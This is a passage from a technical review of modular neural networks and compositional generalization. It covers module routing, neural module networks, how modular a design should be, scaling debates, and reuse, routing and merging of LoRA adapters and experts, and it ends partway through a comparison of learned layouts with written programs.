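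### How much help the learner had

The result supports the idea that modules can be recombined, but the designers supplied much of the solution. A reducer can only turn three symbols into one, which matches the number, operator, number triples that make up arithmetic expressions. The router still had to learn that the middle symbol should be an operator and which operators to apply first.

A version trained without the curriculum generalised less well. With four reducers and no translators, the model learned the training pairs but failed on new ones, probably because each reducer could learn one target language. Adding five translators, which the model did not need to fit the training data, let some runs reach 100%. Chang and colleagues say that the joint training is tricky to tune and that finding the subproblems without a curriculum or restricted modules is a major challenge.

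In their other experiment, the model had to undo distortions of handwritten digits so that a classifier trained on normal digits could recognize them. Each training image had undergone two changes, such as a rotation and then a shift. One module could only rotate, one could only rescale and several could only shift. The researchers set the number of steps the model took and gradually increased the size of the shifts.

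On the combinations it had trained on, the routed model did worse than both baselines, a fine-tuned classifier and a network that learned a single general correction. The general-correction network also did best on new pairs of changes. But on images with three changes, the routed model was more than three times as accurate as either baseline. The general-correction network could also rotate, scale and shift images, so these operations alone don't explain the gap. Applying them one at a time seems to have helped on longer combinations, though here too the designers had chosen the steps.

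### Connecting the modules in the right shape

Neural module networks, which assemble a layout of modules for each question, depend more heavily on their designers' choices. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested which of these choices matter. Their dataset, SQOOP, pairs images of five scattered letters and digits with yes/no questions of the form "is X left of Y?". With 36 characters and four spatial relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

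In the hardest version, each character appears on the left side of a question with only one partner. The training set then covers 144 questions, and the test covers the other 4,896. Every version has a million training examples, so a shortage of images can't explain a failure. Every image contains both characters named in the question. When the answer is "no", other characters are placed to mislead a model that checks only one of the two.

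The module networks have three modules, one for each word, and the study compared two ways to connect them:

```
tree     relation( X(image), Y(image) )
chain    relation( Y( X(image) ) )
```

The tree was nearly perfect on the hardest version, where the chain was barely better than guessing. The chain learned easily when training covered every question, but it still failed when each character had 18 partners in training. In a chain, the module for Y only receives images that the module for X has already processed. If training pairs Y with only one or two Xs, the module for Y can learn something that works only after those. In a tree, the module for Y receives the same kind of input whatever X is. Giving every module in the chain direct access to the image raised the chain's accuracy to about the level of the monolithic models.

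FiLM, which has no modules, got 34.7% of the hardest test wrong, and MAC got 13.7% wrong. Two older monolithic designs could not learn even the easy versions of SQOOP. MAC solved the hardest version in 3 of 15 runs, with an error of about 0.5%. In those runs, one of its units had learned to attend to X and another to Y, which the tree does by design.

To test whether a model could find the tree for itself, Bahdanau and colleagues gave a network a choice between the two layouts and trained the probability of each. They tried one module design with separate convolution weights for each word, and another with shared weights in which the word rescales the features. The table shows results on the hardest version of SQOOP.

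| Module design | Tree probability at start | Tree probability after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Separate weights | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Separate weights | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Shared weights | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Shared weights | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Shared weights | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

When the tree started with a probability of 0.1, training never found it. The researchers consider 0.1 a lucky start, since real problems have far more than two possible layouts. Training probably failed because a chain can also fit 144 questions, so the training loss barely favours the layout that generalises.

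They also kept the tree fixed and let each module learn which word of the question to attend to. With one partner per character, the average error was 27.2%. With two partners, 9 of 10 runs were almost perfect, whereas MAC succeeded in 1 of 10. Slightly more varied training questions therefore helped the network with the right layout much more than they helped MAC.

### What passes between modules

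The right layout of modules is not always enough to solve a new combination. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) tested models trained on CLEVR, a dataset of generated questions about simple objects. CLEVR uses matching phrases, such as "the same size as the brown cube", only in certain kinds of question. CLOSURE puts them into other kinds, for example after an "or" or in a question that compares two objects. CLEVR includes all the words and operations in these questions, but its question generator never combines them in these ways.

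The researchers compared two module designs. In the older one, by Johnson and colleagues, modules pass each other a stack of feature maps covering the whole image. In the new one, each module processes the image directly and passes on only a vector. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results for Yi and colleagues' system, which runs ordinary program code instead of modules.

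| Where the matching phrase appears | MAC | Feature maps, correct programs | Vectors, correct programs | Vectors, predicted programs | Exact functions, predicted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a spatial phrase | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| Inside a spatial phrase | 76.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| In a comparison | 65.3 | 90.7 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| In a comparison with a spatial phrase | 66.2 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
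| Joined to a spatial phrase by "and" | 63.7 | 64.9 | 86.3 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| After "or" | 75.2 | 44.8 | 91.5 | 64.9 | 69.5 |
| After "or", with a spatial phrase | 70.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 | 47.4 | 50.4 |

Even with correct programs, modules that exchange feature maps did worse on six of the seven tests than on the most similar CLEVR questions. The vector modules nearly always matched their CLEVR accuracy. Feature maps have room for incidental details that the module receiving them can come to rely on, and those details change when a different module produces the maps. In follow-up tests, shrinking the maps to a vector by keeping only the largest value of each feature appeared to be a key part of the improvement. It is still unclear why the feature-map design was perfect on SQOOP with a tree layout.

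The last two columns show a different failure. Yi and colleagues' functions are exact, but accuracy on the "and" test was only 33.3% because the program generator could not write programs for questions with an unfamiliar structure. In a model that chooses its own path, both the router and the modules need to generalise.

Fine-tuning the models on 36 questions from each test repaired much of this. When the questions came with correct programs, the model with exact functions scored about 100% on every test. Without them, the generator had to find the programs by REINFORCE, and on the "and" test the right program was so improbable that the generator never sampled it. MAC, which needs no programs, reached 93% on that test but stayed at 81% to 83% on the comparisons.

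*What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) tested what happens when each module has access to only its own part of a problem. The system chains four copies of a small frozen language model, each passing two vectors to the next. The copies share one adapter (a small set of added trainable parameters). Each problem applies up to three instructions to a number, with arithmetic modulo 17. For example, starting from 5, "double and add 3" gives 13, "multiply by 5" gives 65, which is 14 modulo 17, and "subtract 4" gives 10.

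Marincat trained ten pairs of systems that differed only in their attention masks. In each pair, one system let each copy read only its own instruction, while the other let each copy read all of them. On new programs with three instructions, the restricted systems scored between 58% and 93%. Nine of the ten unrestricted systems scored between 5% and 11%, close to the 6% expected from guessing, even though they had learned all the two-instruction training programs perfectly. When each copy could see the whole program, training mostly led the systems to memorise programs instead of carrying out the steps.

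In the restricted systems, the vectors appear to carry the running value. When Marincat replaced a message with one from a different problem that had reached the same number, the answer stayed right 94% to 100% of the time in the six systems examined. The tenth unrestricted system scored 84%, so restriction is not essential. The comparison is also confounded because the mask identifies each copy's instruction, and the unrestricted copies lack this information. The median restricted score on three instructions was 69.88%, just below the 70% Marincat had set in advance as a condition of success.

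### How finely to divide the work

Designers also have to decide how much each module should cover. One module could handle all colours, or red and green could each have their own. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) compared three degrees of modularity: one module for all subtasks, one for each group of related subtasks, and one for each subtask. They varied the degree of modularity separately in the image encoder, the modules of the layout and the final classifier. The models always received the correct layout.

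One set of tests used handwritten digits that vary in colour, size and brightness. The 10 digits, 5 colours, 3 sizes and 3 light conditions make 450 combinations, and training covered only some of them. Every design was close to 100% accurate on the familiar combinations. On new ones, accuracy could be very low, and it differed between designs by up to about 15 percentage points. Grouped modules did best, and a single module for everything did worst. Most of the benefit came from splitting the image encoder, which most module networks share among all their modules. An encoder that serves both colour and shape questions can learn to associate a colour with the shapes that appeared with it in training.

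Having more modules leaves each with less data, so the researchers repeated two of the tests with ten times as many examples of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations did not improve.

They then gave the vector-passing network from CLOSURE a separate image encoder for each of eight groups of subtasks. They tested it on a version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap their permitted colours after training.

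| | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared encoder | 98.0% | 73.2% |
| One encoder per group | 94.4% | 77.3% |

On new combinations, the separate encoders raised accuracy from 40% to 52% for questions that ask for an object's shape, but lowered it from 89% to 79% for questions that ask whether two objects have the same shape. They also lowered accuracy on familiar combinations by 3.6 points. On SQOOP with only the two relevant characters in each image, a finer division helped, with one intermediate module per subtask scoring 88.5% against 84% for one shared module. The best degree of modularity therefore depends on the problem, and D'Amario and colleagues set it by hand.

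### The reply from monolithic models

Most of the monolithic models that did badly in these tests were small and trained on narrow data, so larger models with more data might close the gap. An early test of this idea, *-CFQ* (2020), found that new combinations remained a challenge at every training size in a language task, though more data kept helping.

Later work suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) describes training image classifiers to name two properties, such as colour and shape. If each property has n values, there are n² combinations, and each value appears in k of them during training. With n = 4 and k = 2, the model sees 8 of the 16 combinations. Adding more images of those 8 did not help with the other 8, which matches what D'Amario and colleagues found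 with digits. Raising n or k did help. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test combinations, so stopping training at a bad moment does not explain the failures.

With enough variety, the networks came to represent an image as a sum of one vector for each property. The benefit is easy to see with an example. If u(blue circle) = blue + circle, and likewise for the other combinations, then

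u(blue square) = u(blue circle) + u(red square) − u(red circle).

A model that has seen the three combinations on the right therefore already has the vector for a blue square. Uselis and colleagues prove that when the features have this structure, two combinations per value are enough to generalise to all the others. Large pretrained models such as CLIP have this structure only in part, and they generalised better than chance but far from perfectly. Real training data also lack variety. In LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", occur rarely or never.

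Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) make the strongest case for monolithic networks in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They generated families of tasks from M hidden modules, each a weight matrix, with each task using a weighted sum of up to K of them. An ordinary feed-forward network received an input and a code for the task, and was tested on tasks outside its training set. Accuracy on the new tasks rose as the network grew and as it trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the outputs, even when the code scrambled the list of modules or consisted only of worked examples.

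They also prove that a feed-forward network can approximate such a family to within an error ε using on the order of M + 1/√ε neurons. The number of neurons grows only in proportion to the number of modules, M, while the number of tasks grows much faster. For example, there are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16 and 4,960 ways to choose 3 out of 32. Memorising every task soon takes more neurons than learning the modules. But the theorem shows only that such a network exists, and it is an open question whether gradient descent must find it.

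The result holds only if every module appears in some training task and no group of modules is always kept separate from the rest. If modules 1 to 8 never occur together with modules 9 to 16, several different rules fit all the training tasks but disagree about the mixed ones, and the training tasks don't determine which rule is right. Accuracy also dropped when some modules appeared very rarely, but not when some appeared unusually often.

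The two sides disagree less than they seem to. On the hardest version of SQOOP, a tree of modules can generalise from data too narrow for monolithic models. Redhardt and colleagues show that a monolithic model can generalise without a tree when the data cover the combinations well. They accept that architecture affects how much data a model needs, since transformers improved faster than plain feed-forward networks in their tests. The underlying modules of real data are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether the coverage is good enough.

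### How much data a modular structure saves

Suppose a network has to learn four unrelated functions, each of one variable, and every example includes an input for all four. If ten points are enough to learn one function, a network with four separate channels could learn all of them from about ten examples. A network that mixes its inputs may treat the problem as one function of four variables, and a grid with ten points per variable has 10,000 points. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) summarises analyses in which a monolithic network tends to need more examples as the effective dimension of the task grows, while a modular network can manage with a constant number on controlled benchmarks.

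That saving depends on the network being divided in the same way as the task. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) tested whether training can produce this division, using the task above with four random functions. A fully connected network learned the task but mixed the four signals in its hidden layers, and adding noise of constant size to its neurons did not change this. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the connections separated into four independent groups.

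For a network with one hidden layer, they calculated the extra loss that the noise causes:

ΔL = σ² Σ W² |h|^α

Here h is a hidden neuron's activity, W is the weight on one of its outgoing connections, σ sets the strength of the noise, and the sum covers all connections. The exponent α controls how fast the noise grows with activity. If α is 0, the formula reduces to the usual penalty on large weights, which does not favour separating signals. If α is 1 or 2, the penalty is large for a neuron that is active and has strong connections. A neuron that mixes two signals is active whenever either signal is, so keeping the signals in separate neurons lowers the penalty. Adding a penalty of this form to the loss separates the signals even without noise.

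However, the penalty works only with enough training data, and the amount needed rises exponentially with the number of functions, so a network that has to discover the division loses the reduction in training data that the division was meant to bring. Networks that had the four channels from the start generalised better and gave good answers outside the range of their training data. This agrees with Mittal and colleagues' benchmark, where models given a perfect assignment of modules beat those that had to learn one.

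*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error of a model that learns only how to mix existing modules, which are experts that have already been trained. The bound depends on the complexity of the mixing rule, while the usual bound for a single model retrained on all the data depends on the complexity of the whole model. If the experts cover separate kinds of data, the mixture needs far fewer examples than the single model, though the true gap could be smaller because the comparison is between two upper bounds.

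### Practising skills inside compositions

Language models that write out their reasoning face the same problem, because they must chain familiar steps in new orders. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using a language model whose "modules" are learned skills with no parameters of their own. The skills were 24 functions that transform a string of letters, and ten routing patterns determined which earlier results each step received. For example, the last of three steps might use only the first step's output, or the outputs of the first two joined together.

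In training, the model first imitated correct worked solutions that chain three steps, then learned by reinforcement from the final answer alone. The table shows accuracy on new chains of four steps.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on single skills | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on three-step chains | 42.6% |

All three models started from the same imitation stage, and both reinforcement runs had the same number of training steps. Practising the skills one at a time helped much less than practising them together. Training only on chains also taught the single skills, and reinforcement raised accuracy on them by 43.7 points over imitation.

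The researchers then removed 8 of the 24 skills from the reinforcement stage. When they added the skills back on their own, the model did not learn to use them in longer chains, but when they added them back inside chains, it recovered most of what it had lost. The same happened when they removed a routing pattern. In that case, shallower chains helped more than deeper ones, perhaps because a short chain makes it easier to work out what the pattern does.

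Kong and colleagues prove a condition under which such recombination works. Roughly, every pair of parts that meet in the new problem must have met in the same way somewhere in training, though not necessarily all in the same problem. That helps to explain why training on shallow chains can be enough. Ten modules allow a million six-step paths, but these contain only 100 different ordered pairs of neighbours, all of which can occur in chains of two. A chain on SQOOP with one partner per character clearly violates the condition, which resembles the one Redhardt and colleagues found for feed-forward networks.

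The way the data was split between the two stages also mattered. The model generalised best when the reinforcement stage used combinations that did not appear in the imitation stage, and worst when the imitation stage had already covered them all. But the imitation stage still had to include the individual skills. Leaving out four of them lowered accuracy on new three-step chains from 55% to 36%, even though the reinforcement stage included every skill. On familiar chains, accuracy fell by only two points.

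The tasks were artificial, and even the best model got more than half of the new four-step chains wrong. To check ordinary models, the researchers compared two versions of a Qwen model on 643 mathematics problems. The version trained with reinforcement learning used more varied sequences of two or three steps, which fits the idea that it recombines skills more freely. The researchers did not test whether that variety helps the model solve new kinds of problems.

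## Reusing trained modules on new tasks

The models in the last section learned their modules in order to recombine them, but most of the modules people share come from separate projects. They are usually adapters for a frozen large model. *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 17,000 adapters were available in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Someone with a new task can train another adapter from scratch or try to reuse these.

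Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, measured how much reuse helps. They trained adapters on 256 language tasks and then taught twelve other tasks to Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Without any adapter, Phi-2 scored 22.2 on a measure of how closely its answers match reference answers.

| Starting point for the new task | All training data | A tenth of the data |
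|---|---|---|
| A new adapter | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| One adapter trained on all 256 tasks | 75.8 | 56.4 |
| 256 adapters, weighted equally | 76.9 | 62.5 |
| Ten adapters, one per cluster of similar tasks, with learned weights | 78.8 | 68.2 |

The best adapter library adds about 3 points when the new task has plenty of data and 14 when data are scarce. With a tenth of the data, ten adapters trained on randomly grouped tasks scored 67.6, so having several adapters to mix mattered more than how the researchers grouped the tasks.

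### A LoRA adapter as a module

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It changes a layer's output from Wx to

h′ = Wx + BAx

where x is the layer's input, W is its frozen weight matrix, and A and B are the trainable matrices. A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change to the output. The rank r is small. For a W with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, which has 1,048,576 parameters, an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 1,024 × 16 = 32,768, about 3% as many. Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, adapted four such matrices in each of the 24 layers of BART Large, a language model. That makes about 3.1 million parameters per adapter, or 0.78% of the model.

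Adapters trained separately on a frozen model share no trainable parameters, so training one neither harms nor helps the others. More German training data improves the German adapter but does not change the Dutch one.

Ostapenko and colleagues tested when this isolation hurts performance. For pairs of tasks, they trained one adapter per task and then one adapter on both. The joint adapter helped more when the weights of the two separate adapters were more alike. They used this result to build the ten clusters in the table. They trained separate adapters for the first 40% of the training steps, grouped the tasks whose adapters were most alike, and trained one adapter per group for the remaining steps. This method requires all the data to be in one place.

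### Learning which task uses which module

Polytropon, the method of Ponti and colleagues, learns a small set of adapters together with a matrix that records which task uses which. The entry zᵢⱼ is 1 if task i uses module j and 0 otherwise. The parameters for task i are

θᵢ = θ₀ + Σⱼ zᵢⱼφⱼ / Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

where θ₀ is the frozen model and φⱼ is module j. The division keeps the update from growing with the number of modules in use. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 subsets. In one such model, judging whether a sentence is grammatical used module 1, judging whether one sentence follows from another in a small dataset used module 2, and a larger dataset of the second kind used both.

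The matrix entries are discrete, so the researchers trained them with a two-option form of Gumbel-softmax. They also gave the matrix a higher learning rate than the modules, because otherwise every task may use every module and no module specialises. Rosenbaum and colleagues, by contrast, got better results when the router learned more slowly than the modules.

The method needs data from all the training tasks together, a task label for each example, and a few examples of the new task. After training on 120 tasks, it averaged 56.9 on 20 new ones, compared with 53.9 for one shared adapter and 49.4 for separate adapters. When people assigned modules by type of task, such as question answering, the average was 43.0. About three quarters of the method's lead over the shared adapter comes from two of the 20 tasks, so the lead is less solid than it looks.

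That test had no oracle, but the designers of a grid-world game had provided something like one by listing the skills that each of its eight levels requires. An agent using the learned matrix needed fewer practice games than one using the designers' list. Ponti and colleagues suggest that practice on one level helps with others in ways the list leaves out. In Mittal and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, the true division beat the learned ones.

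### Merging experts by their routing weights

SMEAR, which Muqeeth and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no task labels. Its router reads an example and gives each expert a weight αᵢ. The model then averages the experts' parameters and runs the single merged expert:

output = f(u, Σᵢ αᵢθᵢ)

where u is the input and θᵢ is the parameters of expert i. Nothing in this formula is a discrete choice, so backpropagation trains the router exactly.

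Merging also adds little computation. If each expert maps d numbers to m and back for each of L tokens, running one expert takes about 4Ldm operations, and averaging N experts adds 2Ndm. With 128 tokens and eight experts, one expert takes 512dm operations, SMEAR takes 528dm, and running all eight takes 4,096dm. The saving disappears if the router chooses weights for each token, so SMEAR chooses them once per example.

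Averaging adapters' parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. For example, if two adapters each multiply their input by B × A, with B = 1 and A = 4 in one and B = 4 and A = 1 in the other, averaging their outputs multiplies the input by 4, but averaging their parameters multiplies it by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. SMEAR's experts train in merged form from the start, so training can make them compatible, but experts from separate projects have had no such training.

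The researchers tested SMEAR on eight of the nine datasets in GLUE, a language benchmark, and on DomainNet, which has pictures in six styles. The table gives average scores.

| Method | GLUE | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| SMEAR | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| One expert with as many parameters as all of SMEAR's | 80.2 | 60.8 |
| Expert chosen by dataset label | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Polytropon's matrix | 81.0 | 61.9 |
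| Best hard router | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| All experts run, outputs averaged | 81.7 | 62.9 |

Routing by dataset label is the closest thing to an oracle here, and SMEAR beat it on both collections, probably because the label keeps most related datasets from sharing an expert. SMEAR's lead over the single large expert on GLUE is weaker evidence, because almost all of it comes from the grammatical acceptability dataset. The two models are nearly level on the other seven.

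SMEAR needs the data from every task during training, and this test used the same tasks throughout. In concurrent work, Ted Zadouri and colleagues merged LoRA experts in the same way and found that their model generalised to unseen tasks better than a fully fine-tuned one.

### Routers for adapters trained apart

Often nobody can collect all the training data. PHATGOOSE, the 2024 method of Muqeeth and colleagues, asks each contributor for one extra step. After training an adapter for 1,000 steps, the contributor freezes it and trains a gate for another 100 steps on the same data. The layer's output becomes

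Wu + BAu · σ(v · u)

where σ squashes its input to between 0 and 1, and v is the only part that trains. The vector v comes to resemble the activations for which the adapter is useful. Contributors then share their adapters and gates. For each token at each layer, the combined model compares the activation with every v and runs the two closest adapters, with no further training.

Ostapenko and colleagues' method, Arrow, computes an adapter's routing vector from its weights, so it needs nothing extra from whoever trained the adapter. The vector is the input direction that the adapter changes most, which is the first right singular vector of BA. Arrow scores an activation by the absolute value of its dot product with this vector, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. For example, a rank-1 adapter with A = (3, 4) has the routing vector (0.6, 0.8), so an activation of (1, 2) scores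 2.2 and an activation of (2, −1) scores 0.4.

The table shows Arrow's average accuracy on ten new tasks, with no training on those tasks.

| Library | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| One shared adapter | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| 256 adapters, averaged | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| 256 adapters, Arrow | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| Ten cluster adapters, averaged | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Ten cluster adapters, Arrow | 67.4 | 63.9 |

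Arrow beat the shared adapter by about one point without pooling any data. On the tasks the 256 adapters were trained on, it nearly matched an oracle that always picks the right adapter. With ten adapters, however, plain averaging did about as well as routing.

PHATGOOSE's tests used the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an older language model. The oracle in these tests picks the single adapter that scores best on each test set, information a real router would not have. "T0 tests" and "BIG-bench Hard" are collections of tasks that none of the adapters trained on.

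| Method | T0 tests, 36 adapters | BIG-bench Hard, 36 adapters | BIG-bench Hard, 166 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHATGOOSE | 56.9 | 34.9 | 35.6 |
| Arrow | 55.1 | 33.6 | 30.6 |
| All adapters averaged | 45.4 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 51.6 | 34.9 | no matching model |
| Oracle | 57.2 | 42.2 | 45.5 |

The model trained on all tasks came from another group, so its training may explain part of the 5-point gap on the T0 tests. In the last two columns, going from 36 to 166 adapters raised the oracle's score by 3.3 points and PHATGOOSE's by only 0.7. The larger library held better adapters for these tasks, but the router mostly did not select them.

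The oracle uses only one adapter at a time, so other methods can outperform it. On one dataset, PHATGOOSE beat it by 10% while almost never using the adapter the oracle chose.

Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, get better results by giving the router a little data. For each of a range of common tasks, they collect a small labelled set and test the adapters on it to find the best one. The router sends a new question to the adapters chosen for the most similar tasks. With 48 adapters for Llama 2, this method reached 101.2% of the score of an oracle that knows the task, and it beat the strongest earlier method by 5.2 points on unseen tasks. It did about as well with a pool of more than 1,500 public adapters.

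### Private data in one model

LoRA adapters are small, which limits how much they can learn. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) instead lets each data owner train a full-sized expert. Each owner copies the feed-forward layers of a public language model with 7 billion parameters, keeps the originals as a second expert, and trains only the copies and one row of the router. The other owners never see its data. Since every new expert is trained alongside the same public expert, the researchers can combine the new experts by stacking their router rows.

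Each row was trained against the public expert alone, so it may send too many tokens to its own expert once other owners' experts are present. The researchers therefore subtract a margin from that expert's score. If the public expert scores 2.0 on a token and the news expert 2.3, a margin of 0.5 lowers the news expert's score to 1.8, and the token goes to the public expert.

With experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the average scores on 24 tests were:

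| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Weighted average of the models' parameters | 42.2 |
| Weighted average of their predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, no joint training | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned on public text | 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts, half the data, same compute | 46.3 |
| Mixture of experts, all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

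FlexOlmo outperforms every way of merging the separate models. It also outperforms a mixture of experts trained jointly with the same compute, but only because that compute was enough to train the joint model on just half the data. Joint training on all the data scores 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, and this gap is the performance lost by keeping the data separate.

An owner can withdraw a dataset by removing the expert trained on it. In a larger version with seven private datasets, removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news and barely affected the other tests. The weights can still leak training data. When the researchers prompted FlexOlmo with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it reproduced 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. The researchers used public data in place of private data, and each dataset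 had a clear subject. Wang and colleagues, who built EMO to avoid fixed domains, object that domain labels are often ambiguous and make the model harder to apply to new domains.

### Routing, merging and joint training

*Model Merging* (2026) distinguishes a static merge, which combines the weights once for all inputs, from routing-based merging, which combines them differently for each input. A static merge is simpler and needs no router, but *SEQR* (2025) found that every routing method it tested clearly beat plain averaging on the tasks its ten adapters were trained on. Averaging also tends to perform worse as a library grows, because more adapters interfere with one another in the same weights.

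The most direct comparison with joint training is in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), which extended a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model with mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Mathematics and code needed a large extra stage of pretraining on subject text, which some of the baselines skip.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
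|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Separate experts and a router | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Joint retraining without extra pretraining | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| Joint retraining with extra pretraining | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |
| Merged weights without extra pretraining | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
| Merged weights with extra pretraining | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |

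Joint retraining with every stage performed best, mainly because of its results on code. Merging performed very poorly after the extra pretraining, probably because the separate models had diverged too much for their average to be useful. The routed model did better than joint retraining on safety. Safety has no reinforcement learning stage, and in joint training, later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can erode what the model learned about it. The comparison slightly favors the routed model because it has five sets of feed-forward layers, while the retrained model has one.

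FlexOlmo's recipe failed in this setting. The tool-use expert has to learn new special tokens, and it scored 20.3 on tool use with the shared layers frozen, compared with 46.4 when Morrison and colleagues unfroze the layers that read and write tokens. They therefore unfreeze shared layers in stages and average them across experts at the end. They then train the router on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all the subjects, so the data are no longer fully separate.

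*Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that merging usually does worse than multi-task training and is most useful when the training data are unavailable. One exception is *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026), where four merged experts did better than one fully fine-tuned model with about the same total training data and compute. Merging can also be combined with routing. In image generation, *MORE* (not the *MoRE* cited earlier on expert load) merges a whole pool of adapters once and then routes the parts of the merged adapter, which worked better than routing the original adapters.

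### When a question needs two adapters in turn

Routing does worst when an answer depends on chaining what two adapters learned. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on facts such as "Zint's spouse is Frosk" and another on facts such as "Frosk lives in London". They asked the model where Zint's spouse lives. Fewer than 10% of the answers were right, whether they averaged the two adapters or routed with Arrow. Larger models did no better, and asking the model to reason step by step did not fix the problem. Accuracy improved when the library included a third adapter trained directly on where people's spouses live, though routing still sometimes failed with small models or invented names.

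Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer. Each adapter adds its own change to the layer's output, so the model produces a mixture of two answers, whereas answering the question requires applying the second fact to the result of the first. With the toy modules at x = 2, doubling and then adding 3 gives 7, but adding the two modules' separate outputs gives 4 + 5 = 9. The proof does not rule out that a deeper model could use one adapter in an early layer and the other in a later one, but the experiments suggest that this seldom happens. The new tasks on which PHATGOOSE and Arrow did well may have been closer to the training tasks.

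### Sharing, isolation, storage and router errors

Training modules separately saves the most training when modules are often added or replaced. If a team adds four subjects one at a time and retrains on everything each time, it trains on 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 subjects' worth of data, compared with 4 if it trains a separate expert module for each subject. For ten subjects, the totals are 55 and 10. Morrison and colleagues replaced their code expert with a better one and raised the code score by 16.5 points, while no other score moved by more than two points. Replacing the starting model, however, requires retraining every expert.

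Experts trained in isolation also need general data in addition to data from their own subject. When Morrison and colleagues trained the mathematics expert on mathematics alone, its overall score fell from the starting model's 31.3 to 25.8. Mixing in general training data raised it to 36.8. Every expert therefore repeats some of the same general training, which a joint model would do once.

Storage grows with each module. At 0.78% of the model per adapter, 256 adapters take up twice as much space as the model itself, and full-sized experts take up far more. FlexOlmo with eight experts has 37 billion parameters, up from 7 billion. Routing doesn't always save much computation, because a model may need most of its modules running to perform well. Morrison and colleagues' model scored 48.2 with four of its five experts running, but only 36.8 with three.

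Larger libraries also give the router more chances to choose wrongly and require more computation. With 1,500 adapters and 32 layers, Arrow makes 48,000 comparisons for every token, while the method of Dhasade and colleagues makes one comparison per representative task for each question. Poor routing can also give worse results than using a single expert for every question. In the FlexOlmo experiments, Shi and colleagues used a language model to send each question to one expert. The average score was about 40 with either of two language models as the router, below the 42.5 of the mathematics expert alone. On the mathematics tests, the worse of the two routers scored 21.5, although the library contained an expert that scored 50.4.

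## Language models that build the graph

In the FlexOlmo experiments, a language model only chose which expert should answer each question. A language model can also write the whole composition as a short program whose modules can be entire models, search engines or ordinary code. VisProg (2022) and ViperGPT (2023) did this for questions about images. Both rely on a pretrained language model that was not trained on correct programs and is given at most a few examples. *A Vision-Language Agent System for Compositional Reasoning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VisProg's programs as sequences of calls to a fixed list of modules and ViperGPT's as ordinary Python.

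### A program in place of a layout

Suppose the image shows several packets of food and the question is "Of the noodles, which one has the most calories?" A later system of the same kind, which Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Set Program Synthesizer*, describe, writes this program:

```
SELECT(MAX(CALORIES), FILTER(objects, class='noodles'))
```

A separate engine then runs it. The FILTER step finds five packets of noodles. For each one, the engine tries to read the calories from the packaging and, if that fails, looks up the product's name in a table. The values are 210, 220, 190, 240 and 200, so MAX gives 240 and SELECT returns the soba.

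A neural module network would answer through a layout, which is also a tree, but the two approaches differ in almost everything else.

| | Learned layout | Written program |
|---|---|---|
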